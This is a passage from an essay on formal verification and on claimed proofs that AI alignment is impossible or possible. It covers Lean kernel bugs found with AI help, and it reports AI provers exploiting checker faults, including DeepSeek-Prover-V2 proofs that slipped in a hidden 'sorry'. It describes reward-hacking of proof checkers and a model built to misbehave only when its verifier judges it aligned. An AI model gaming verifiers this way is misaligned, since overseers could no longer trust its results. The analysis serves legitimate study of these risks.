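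The difference between a design and a machine also mattered for VIPER, the British microprocessor over which Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence. Both sides of the Fetzer quarrel cited Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who worked on proofs about the chip. Ardis and colleagues recommended Cohn's technical report on VIPER as a current reference. Fetzer recommended Cohn's next paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, for its sensitivity to the issues he had raised, though he admitted he was surprised that Cohn rejected his analysis. The technical report was about VIPER's "block model", a description of the chip's design. A theorem about that description applies to a finished chip only if the chip matches the description. Customers who saw an advertisement for a mathematically proved microprocessor could easily have missed this condition.

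### A verified program and the software beneath it

Most verified programs also depend on ordinary software. The case of lean-zip shows where this can cause trouble. Ten AI agents built it as a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of their main theorems, in words, is:

> For any sequence of bytes shorter than one gigabyte, and any compression level, compressing the sequence and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original.

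A later version of this *round-trip theorem*, in a June presentation from Lean (2026), replaces the one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size that the user chooses.

lean-zip has a machine-checked theorem that decompressing data it has compressed returns the original. The theorem covers far more inputs than anyone could test, but a compressor and decompressor that both left all data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would probably send something else. lean-zip has other theorems about its compression and decompression code, so it does not depend on this one alone.

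In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reported an attempt to break lean-zip. kirancodes removed all the theorems and documentation from the code before giving it to Anthropic's AI model Claude, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude mainly used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one problem in an unverified part of lean-zip and another in Lean itself.

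The bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which none of the theorems covered. Each archive records how much compressed data it contains. lean-zip reserved memory based on that number without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in the Lean *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. The computer holds this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, which is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the calculation is:

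> n + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. Anything beyond the 23 bytes would overwrite other parts of memory. A 156-byte archive could trigger this fault too. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because the theorems assume that the runtime works.

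kirancodes considers the absence of faults in the verified code the remarkable result. It is a good result, but the number of runs makes it look stronger than it is. The fuzzers were looking mainly for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's type system prevents most memory faults even in programs that nobody has verified. Claude also gave the type system much of the credit. The test is therefore better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the round-trip theorem.

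An experiment from 2011 gives more direct evidence that the proofs themselves help. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results, so it can catch wrong answers as well as crashes. They used it to test CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs for most of its stages. As kirancodes recalls, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but found some in its unverified front end, which first processes the source code.

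### Bugs in the checker

A proof assistant is a large program, but only a small part of it, the *kernel*, decides whether to accept a proof. Mistakes in the rest usually do no harm, because the kernel will reject a bad proof. A kernel bug is more serious, because anyone who can use it to prove a contradiction can then prove any statement. Developers have written independent kernels for Lean, such as Nanoda, so that people can check the same proof with more than one program.

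On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar produced the disproof with AI help, and it passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda.

The disproof depended on separate bugs in the two kernels. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' explanation. Lean users can define a new type of data partly in terms of an existing type, which may take other expressions as parameters. To check such a definition, Lean's kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type. If none of the existing type's fields mentioned a parameter, the auxiliary type left that parameter out, and the kernel never checked the expression the user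 had supplied for it. The false disproof had a malformed expression in that place. Nanoda did check the expression, but its own bug made it accept that kind of malformed expression.

The bug took three days to identify. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released it in Lean 4.32.2 (2026) the same day. Jeremy Chen had separately reported the Nanoda bug, which Nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report.

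According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 LessWrong post, everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, found the cheat. Kumar had used it mischievously to help launch his company, whose own proof checker comes with a correctness proof. The malformed definition had also reached the kernel directly, bypassing the part of Lean that normally reads a user's code. Lean rejects the same definition with an error when it is written as ordinary Lean code.

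AI systems have made such bugs much easier to find. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura: "This is going to keep happening." Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for the fixed version, Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

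The next month, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported a subtler bug, which he found with the company's internal models. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its cautious test sometimes fails to recognize that they are. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would accept that A equals C, even if a direct test of A and C would have failed. The result therefore depended on the order of the checks. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two false proofs. According to the release notes for Lean (2026) 4.33.1, the developers fixed the bug by storing results only for exact pairs of expressions.

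Nanoda rejected both of those false proofs, but it accepted another that exploited a different bug in the same release. Independent kernels are useful only to the extent that they fail in different ways. The treatment of data types in lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, was copied from the official kernel, so lean4lean also had the bug that the Collatz disproof exploited.

The kernel also relies on the software beneath it. The August release fixed a memory fault in the runtime that an attacker could have used to prove a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text strings, not in the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits found it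 while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

The false proofs above are not a good reason to doubt the theorems that AI systems have proved in Lean, because they all relied on deliberately crafted input, and anyone can run an older proof again on a corrected kernel. But developers also train AI systems by rewarding them when Lean accepts their proofs, so a system that found such input would be rewarded for using it. Something similar may already have happened without a kernel bug. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, Niels Voss recalls that some published proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a fault in an older version of Lean. When a search for a proof failed, Lean could fill the gap with "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, without giving a warning. A routine command that lists a proof's axioms would have revealed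 the placeholder.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post on Lean bugs, have bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass the recommended checks, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max, who works on formal methods and cybersecurity, expects this to happen because AI systems tend to learn to cheat in training and some exploits may be almost impossible to see. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, expects some AI system to try but thinks experts will catch it in time, because they can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways and a trick that gets past the kernel is likely to fail some other test.

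Thomas's argument works best for a short proof or a small trick. He acknowledges that a trick inside a very large proof is a "completely different story", since AI systems can produce 100 million lines of code. He also says his analysis has little depth on cases where the theorem itself is wrongly stated, although such a case would count in Max's favor.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

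Even a perfect kernel cannot detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev calls such *misformalization* the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. It is the same specification gap, but for a mathematical conjecture instead of a program. Someone might translate a program into Lean and prove that the translation behaves like the original, but assume that the original always finishes. The theorem would then not cover cases in which the program runs forever. An AI system that finds a program too complicated to verify might also verify a simplified version instead, which may no longer contain the bug.

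For well-known open problems, the community has a partial remedy. Someone everyone trusts writes a *challenge file* containing the definitions and the theorem, but no proof. Anyone who claims a solution must prove that exact statement. A Lean program called Comparator runs the submitted code in isolation, exports the finished proof in a format that cannot execute anything, and compares it with the challenge file. This stops a submitter from changing the theorem or adding axioms, and it protects against some kinds of malicious code. It did not stop the Collatz trick, which exploited the kernel that Comparator relied on. It also does not catch mistakes in the challenge file.

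The discussion began in December 2025 because people outside mathematics had started using Lean to defend their claims. Jason Rute complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, and that the community gave little guidance on how to verify an important or contested theorem. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and be either congratulated or shown the first error that made it invalid. He thought people had already examined the Lean statement of the hypothesis thoroughly.

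Timothy Chow replied that famous conjectures are the easier case, because many people know what they mean and one careful formal statement can serve for every attempted proof. An ordinary lemma in a new paper is harder, because the average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the one in the paper, even when the author is honest and cooperative. The LessWrong post on Lean bugs recommends treating new formal definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms, because a theorem can depend on either.

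OpenAI raised this problem on a large scale on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

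The checked theorems count as proved, and nobody has to go through their steps again. Readers still have to compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper, and for many of the results this will be Chow's harder case. For the remaining 55% or so, about 400 papers, readers had no such code and would have to examine the steps as well. A proof assistant would catch a sign error in the middle of a calculation, but it could miss one in a definition, because the kernel checks the proof against the definition as written, even if the author meant the opposite sign.

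### What checking leaves to human judgment

Machine checking greatly reduces what a reader has to check for a result such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but a reader who wants to trust a formal version only has to compare the theorem's one-sentence statement with its translation into Lean. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes the division of labor as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda grants that translation is hard, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof at all.

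An author's reputation also matters less. Rute remembers two outsiders who proved theorems close to his own field. Their proofs were unreadable and were confirmed only because mathematicians were willing to work through them anyway. With a formal proof and an agreed statement, the outsiders would not have depended on that willingness, though they would still have needed someone to care about the result. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who helped lead a Lean workshop at the Simons Foundation, points out that journals judge whether a paper is both correct and interesting, while Lean checks only correctness and will certify even a trivial result such as 17 + 18 = 35.

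Miranda's division works less well when people disagree about what they want. Miranda suspects that mathematics could express most of what people care about, even love, and sees no principled reason why feelings or relationships should be an exception. But De Millo and colleagues' argument would still apply, because somebody would have to judge informally whether the formula captured what people mean by love.

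The amount of human work also depends on the length of the formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses definitions that mathematicians have examined for centuries. A statement that an air traffic control system is safe would have to describe aircraft, weather, equipment failures and the habits of controllers, and much of that description would be new. Experts in several fields could take as long to check it as to read a difficult proof, and they would have to compare it with the world, which a kernel cannot do.

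## Proofs that alignment is impossible, and proofs that it is possible

Several authors think they have proved that no safe AI system can exist, or something close to it. If they are right, nobody needs to write or check a specification for one. Most of them start from Rice's theorem, which rests on an older result about programs that never stop.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Some programs run forever, such as one that searches for an odd number divisible by four. A *halting checker* would take any program and any input, and always answer correctly whether the program eventually stops on that input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no halting checker can exist. If one existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes,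 and stops if the answer is no. When D receives its own text, the checker's answer about D is therefore wrong.

A checker for safety leads to the same trouble. Suppose it could tell, for every program, whether that program ever deletes a user's files. Someone could use it as a halting checker:

1. Take any program M and any input i.
2. Write a new program N that runs M on i in a sealed simulation, and deletes the user's files if M ever stops.
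3. Ask the safety checker about N.

The program N deletes the files if the program M stops on input i, and does nothing if M runs forever. A safety checker that worked on every program could tell whether N deletes the files, and therefore whether M stops on i. No program can work that out for every M and i, so the safety checker cannot exist.

This argument doesn't depend on files, and a similar one proves Rice's theorem in general. Computer scientists call a question *undecidable* when no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, as here.

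To apply the theorem to AI, Melo and colleagues assume a "judge" function that approves or rejects each output for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. They also describe how to defeat any supposed verifier by building a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves only if the verdict is "aligned".

### From all programs to the one that people build

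Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can determine whether any given program is safe, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. For any one program, a trivial algorithm gives the right answer, because either "always print safe" or "always print unsafe" must be correct. People may not know which, but the theorem does not prevent them from finding out.

Suppose a program that controls a water heater may calculate anything for up to one second, but can set the temperature only through a final line of code that replaces any value above 60°C with 60°C. If the program runs out of time, the heater stays off. No such program can set the heater above 60°C, because the final line prevents it. Infinitely many programs are safe in this respect for the same reason, including some so complicated that nobody understands how they choose a temperature.

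Melo and colleagues answer the theorem in the same way. Their simplest design runs the judge function on the model's output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to approve. This works for any model that always stops, since otherwise the judge might never receive an output. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. An agent that keeps calling a language model until it has finished its task may never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

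The claim that guaranteed halting also makes alignment decidable goes too far. A program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and misbehave if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves means deciding whether M ever stops. The claim is true if inputs also have a maximum length, because every input could then be tested in principle. In practice, this is infeasible even for short inputs, since 266 bits, or about 33 characters of text, have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

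The judge function is a more serious difficulty. Melo and colleagues assume it already exists and acknowledge that writing it would be the main obstacle in practice. For the water heater it is a single comparison, but for medical advice or a thousand lines of new code, recognizing a harmful output may take as much skill as producing a good one. Their design refutes the claim that Rice's theorem makes alignment impossible, but it does not show how to align a very capable system.

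### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita thinks this answer fails even for finite machines. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. He treats the finite structures as hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He concedes that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though it may take far too long.

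The word "every" causes the same problem here as it did with Rice's theorem. Engineers care about a few safety properties of machines they help design. A single proof can also sometimes cover infinitely many cases, as the proof about the sorting program covers lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a more original argument about self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). He proves that, for certain rules Φ and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. From this he concludes that even if we know x is safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) is. If so, only a system whose behavior has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate.

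This conclusion does not follow, as his own example shows. There, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an output for every input. Φ turns any program into one that gives an output for at most the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and people can know this without calculating anything. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, and the conclusion assumes people already know the answer.

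A weaker conclusion holds. For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe program will stay safe. But developers have some choice of rule. If a water heater program could rewrite everything except its final line, it could keep changing forever and never exceed 60°C. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a program is not an AGI, because he defines AGI partly by unrestricted self-modification. It would then be his definition that excludes the safe systems, and developers could ask whether a very capable system needs that much freedom to modify itself. He also grants that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

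### The Alignment Trap

Real computers have limited memory, so some authors ask how long verification would take rather than whether it is possible at all. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents five "pillars of impossibility". The argument has four stated assumptions:

1. AI systems are flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a set of inputs, and this flexibility grows with their capability.
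2. A system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause a catastrophe on any possible input.
3. The risk of catastrophe never falls as the alignment error rises. This error can be measured as the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely.
4. Society tolerates less and less error as systems become more powerful, until the acceptable error approaches zero.

Yao's best result is about how hard it is to check whether a system is safe. One can build a system that reads a true-or-false value for each of the m variables in a logical formula and acts safely only if those values make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if the formula is true for every combination of values. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is *coNP-complete*, and no known method can always do it quickly. The result still holds if people tolerate a small error rate, but only if the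 rate is below 1/2ᵐ, because a formula that is false for a single combination gives an error rate of 1/2ᵐ.

Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion for high-impact systems. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about 31 times a year. But at that tolerance, the proof works only for formulas with 29 variables or fewer. A formula with 29 variables has about 537 million combinations of values, and an ordinary computer can try all of them. For formulas with more variables, the proof covers only tolerances stricter than one in a billion. A few billion random tests would usually reveal an error rate above one in a billion.

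Yao argues that a powerful system with the wrong objective would search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, so its average behavior on random tests would be a poor guide to its safety. This is a good reason to distrust averages, and people who defend computer networks reason similarly. However, the argument assumes that misaligned systems behave this way, and the theorem does not prove it.

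The geometric part of Yao's argument contains a mistake. Yao claims that the robustly safe settings of a neural network's parameters have *measure zero*, which means that a random choice would have no chance of hitting one. In the proof, Yao gives each setting a safety margin, counts it as safe if the margin is at least ε, and claims that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below ε. This is false if the margin starts well above ε, because Yao also says that the margin varies continuously, so a small enough change can lower it only slightly.

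Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the claim that the set of safe policies has measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (simple rules that turn inputs into actions), 186, or 0.372%, had a hazard probability below 1%. A set of measure zero would have given none. The experiment used a looser standard of safety than the theorem, but Yao presents it as support for the claim.

Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and Yao wrote in June 2025 that a Lean version of the core theorems was in progress. Lean would not have helped with another of Yao's results, where the steps are valid. Yao counts every possible way to answer yes or no to each m-bit input, assumes that exactly one is safe, and concludes that the safe share is 1 in 65,536 when m is 4 and shrinks extremely fast as m grows. The assumption is false for most systems, since a chatbot can answer nearly any question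 harmlessly in many ways. Rarity also matters little when people choose on purpose, as programmers do when they write working sorting programs, which are a tiny share of all strings of characters.

An informal argument that Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox underlies the theorems. It says that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well in the real world. To teach a system those rules, they would need examples that cover every rule in every context, but they would need the list to produce those examples. The premise that the examples must be complete is doubtful. Machine learning is useful because trained systems often handle cases that were missing from their examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do so reliably enough in dangerous situations.

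### A trilemma for verifiers

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues more carefully that a procedure for checking AI systems can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three: it never passes a misaligned system, it never rejects an aligned one, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

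Part of the argument uses a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can do this for every such network. Agarwal also applies Rice's theorem to architectures that can run any program, but notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision.

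In the other part, which concerns evidence, Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of tests, there are two systems that give the same results on all of them although only one is aligned. For example, suppose a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x lies between those two values, so a verifier that tests no input in that gap has to pass both or reject both. More generally, n tests always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems could lie inside it.

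Anyone can solve this example by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, but in the proof, the verifier can learn about the system only by testing it. The result therefore shows a limit on testing, not on proof. Without some further assumption, no finite number of tests can establish what a system does on other inputs. Agarwal's own introduction uses a sorting algorithm to illustrate the difference between testing and proof.

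Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then tried to certify this property with a fast method that calculates bounds on the output. The method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upward. This is weak evidence for the trilemma because exact solvers exist for small networks, and because the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may not have held across the whole region.

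The computational limit remains, but developers can work within it if they accept a verifier that sometimes rejects an aligned system. Wrongly rejecting a safe design wastes time and money, but as long as some useful design passes, nobody has to deploy one that failed. Agarwal accepts this, and recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim state which of the three properties they have given up and which inputs the claim covers. Most current evaluations, such as benchmark scores and attempts by testers to provoke bad behavior, lack the first property, so they can pass a misaligned system.

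### Why the authors choose the worst case

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Yao, Agarwal, and a 2021 result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can always decide whether another program's actions will cause harm. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He still thinks the worst case is the right one to study, because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

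Großmann claims that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. He accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The words "not solvable" in his paper's title are correct about guarantees, but they may lead a reader to expect an argument that AI systems will turn out misaligned.

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) gathers arguments from many fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He studies the hardest case, a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. This is plausible, but the easier systems may be controllable even if the hardest one is not. Yampolskiy leaves those cases for future work, though he grants that people can fully verify a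 program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Yampolskiy needs two more premises to apply his conclusion to the systems people will build. The first is that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but whether it does depends on what developers and governments do. The second is that nothing short of "100% Safe AI" is good enough when humanity's survival is at risk. People already live with small risks of extinction, such as from asteroids, so this premise needs an argument about how much risk is acceptable. A theorem that rules out perfect safety would hold whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in two.

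Yampolskiy also lists more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms. One requires systems of any intelligence to remain "strictly under human control", while another requires only that they behave broadly as their operators intend. Proving that the first requirement is impossible to meet would not prove that the second is.

Großmann sees a deeper problem with definitions, since human values differ between people, change over time, and may change because of AI itself. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its action might have been aligned by the standards of the time, but if transformers later did great harm, someone who judged by results could call it misaligned. This problem counts against impossibility theorems as much as against alignment research. Rice's theorem needs a fixed property, so it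 can't be applied to alignment if nobody can say which programs are aligned.

Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who says friendly AI is impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds. Some humans are nice, and a single counterexample would refute the claim.

### Arguments that aligned AI can exist

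The opening post of the forum thread *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* argues that an outcome of infinite value might exist, that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else, and that an AI system that realized this would become uncontrollable. Humans come up in the thread as a counterexample. Commenters point out that the usual mathematics of expected value doesn't work with infinite values. For example, an action with some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss has no defined expected value.

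One commenter adds that humans are a sort of general intelligence and can be aligned. The post's author replies that lack of power is mostly what restrains corporations and countries, and that countries usually declare independence once they can. The commenter answers that most people would not exterminate the rest of humanity even if they could.

The human example refutes the claim that general intelligence always comes with indifference to others, but it is much weaker evidence that alignment is feasible for systems far more capable than people. No human has had that kind of advantage over everyone else, and those who came closest do not have a reassuring record. People's concern for one another also came from evolution and upbringing, which AI developers do not know how to reproduce. The commenter's standard is also low, because someone who would not exterminate humanity may still refuse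 to do what others intend, and the commenter agrees that most people are not obedient.

Another argument aims to prove that an aligned superintelligence could exist, without showing how to build one:

1. Physics limits how much computation can ever happen, so people can describe any AI system as a finite table that lists an output for every possible input.
2. Suppose that a group of wise human advisers could bring about some good outcome through the advice they give.
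3. One of the possible tables contains exactly the same advice.
4. Therefore some possible AI system would bring about the same outcome.

Even if every step is right, the table does only as well as the advisers, so the argument doesn't show that it is superintelligent. Defining superintelligence as whatever brings about the best possible outcome would make the conclusion true by definition, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that great intelligence and good outcomes go together. And although the table exists in principle, developers could write it down only if they already knew the right advice for every situation.

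A more practical version starts from software copies of trustworthy people, so accurate that no feasible test could distinguish them from the originals. A huge, fast organization of such copies might be superintelligent and still share its members' values. People could at least try to build this, although today's developers train language models instead of copying particular people. This version also assumes that a group is as well-behaved as its members. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues that gives some reason to doubt that assumption. They compared single AI agents with organizations of agents, using models trained to follow written ethical principles. The organizations did better at reaching business goals but worse on ethics.

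The two kinds of proof mostly use different definitions of alignment. The impossibility proofs require correct behavior on every input, and often a guarantee of it. The existence proofs require only that some possible system do no worse than good people would. If avoiding harm is enough, the proof is even easier, because an AI system that refuses every request qualifies. Neither kind of proof addresses whether developers could find, in time, a system that is both very useful and very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is what most people who care about alignment want.

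### What a relevant impossibility theorem would have to show

An impossibility theorem should change people's minds about whether alignment is feasible only if it covers the methods developers could use, rather than all possible programs. It would have to show that any affordable way of designing, training and checking an AI system is likely to produce a misaligned one. Similarly, cryptographers need nearly all the secret keys their method produces to be hard to guess, so knowing that some are does them little good.

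To show that alignment is impossible, a theorem would have to define alignment in a way that allows a small risk, and prove that the actual risk is larger. Proving that nobody can certify a system is not enough, since an uncertified system may still behave well. The theorem would also have to hold when developers can read the system's code and parameters, restrict how it changes itself, and discard any design they cannot verify.

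Finally, the theorem would need an assumption about capability that does not also cover harmless software. Being able to run any program is a poor choice, because a simple interpreter for a programming language can do that with enough memory. If the proof also implies that nobody can make a safe calculator, one of its assumptions must be wrong. A better assumption would describe what the system can achieve in the world, such as outplanning the people who try to stop it, and the proof would have to derive the harm from that ability.

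None of the theorems above meets these requirements. Ellen's essay on the control problem at least addresses machines that might exist, but its argument is in ordinary language and depends on claims about physics and evolution that a theorem about programs cannot establish.

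## An impossibility argument in ordinary language and how it was judged

The argument in Ellen's *The Control Problem* comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist. Ellen, who ran research programs in AI safety, disliked the ambiguous prose and confident tone of a draft by Landry but could not dismiss it. In a three-hour call, some of Landry's answers made sense to Ellen and others sounded like word salad. After months of questions, Ellen was convinced, and he has since written many summaries for other AI safety researchers. Few of those researchers accepted the argument, and much of the debate was about whether it deserved a careful reading.

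### The argument in its best form

Landry and Ellen use "AGI" for a whole population of connected machines, code and factories, which may have no single mind in charge. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The parts of an AGI wear out, so it has to make new ones. It therefore runs mines, chemical plants and chip factories, without human help.
2. Its parts change over time, as it learns new code and builds new hardware.
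3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or produce more of them. These variants become more common, whether or not any AI system planned it.
4. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and chips can run without oxygen or water.
5. Control mechanisms inside the AGI can detect and correct only a small share of these effects, which is too little to stop the selection in step 3.
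6. The environment therefore shifts toward what the machines need, until people cannot survive in it.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, which summarizes one of his dialogues for lay readers, concludes more broadly that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life.

Ellen calls the process in steps 3 and 4 *substrate-needs convergence*. He compares it to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but does nothing to stop it. Ellen admits that the comparison is flawed because the dangerous variants might help the rest of the AGI. In that case the safety mechanisms would be the burden, and selection would remove them.

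Ellen gives several reasons for step 5. Any monitor consists of parts with side effects, which something else would have to monitor. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Checking also takes time, during which a small effect can grow into a large one. He grants that all control is incomplete, and says the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. That is the right question, but his reasons do not answer it, because they show only that an AGI would miss a great many effects, most of which could be harmless.

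### Objections on substance

One commenter objected that an aligned AI in charge of the world would notice the danger and prevent it. The AI could design a successor with error-correcting codes so good that practically none of its copies would ever become corrupted. Such codes work by redundancy. If a computer stores three copies of a bit and takes the majority value, and each copy flips independently with probability p, the chance of an error is about 3p². If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion.

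Ellen replied that the commenter was treating error correction as magic. Designers can protect stored bits because they know what the correct bits are. What counts as an error is much less clear in a neural network's behavior or a factory's effects on the air, and fixing errors at one level does little to fix them at the next. This is a good objection to the commenter's design, since even perfect copies of a program can have harmful effects.

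But a controller may not have to trace every effect to its source. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking air molecules. An AGI could likewise measure oxygen, poisons and people's health, and stop whatever machinery was responsible when something left the safe range. Ellen accepts that temperature and pressure are easy to measure and control, but says that countless other conditions matter too. To make this reply convincing, he would need to show that changes in some of those conditions would kill people before any person or AI system could detect and reverse them.

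Step 1 makes the problem harder. An AGI that can run mines and chip factories for centuries has a great deal of control over its surroundings, which suggests it might also be able to keep the air breathable. Landry and Ellen can answer that selection favors control that keeps the mines and factories running and works against control that keeps the air breathable. Their case then depends on selection being stronger than deliberate upkeep.

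Another critic asked why failures would accumulate until they became lethal. Semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, and their failures do not build up until they kill everyone there, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that these factories depend on a human economy. If they killed too many workers, the rest would refuse to work there, and an AGI that needs no workers would not face this pressure. This is a real difference between the two cases, but, as Ellen acknowledges, it leaves open whether deliberate control would be enough without that pressure.

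The same critic pointed out that people might change what selection favors. Dan Hendrycks, who has made a similar argument from natural selection, suggests carefully designing AI systems' motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. The critic did not see how anyone could be 99% confident that all such measures would fail, since respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong. Ellen replied that Hendrycks considers only competition between whole agents, while selection also acts on their components and can put existing functions to new uses. This reply gives people more to control, but does not show that they can't control it.

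The reader who had asked about toilet training also asked why India still has sacred cows, if a population must eventually take whatever resources it could use. Someone else suggested that the reason is economic, since a family with little land can own a cow that grazes on other people's land. Ellen argued that even if most of an AGI's machines agreed to leave the Earth alone, some would stay, and they would be enough to end human civilization. He is right that one group's restraint does not bind another. But his conclusion covers every possible AGI, including populations of machines that police their own members.

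This reader concluded that Landry and Ellen had, at best, arguments for practical unsolvability. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development. This weaker conclusion is much easier to defend because it requires only evidence that control is likely to fail.

### Christiano's light reading

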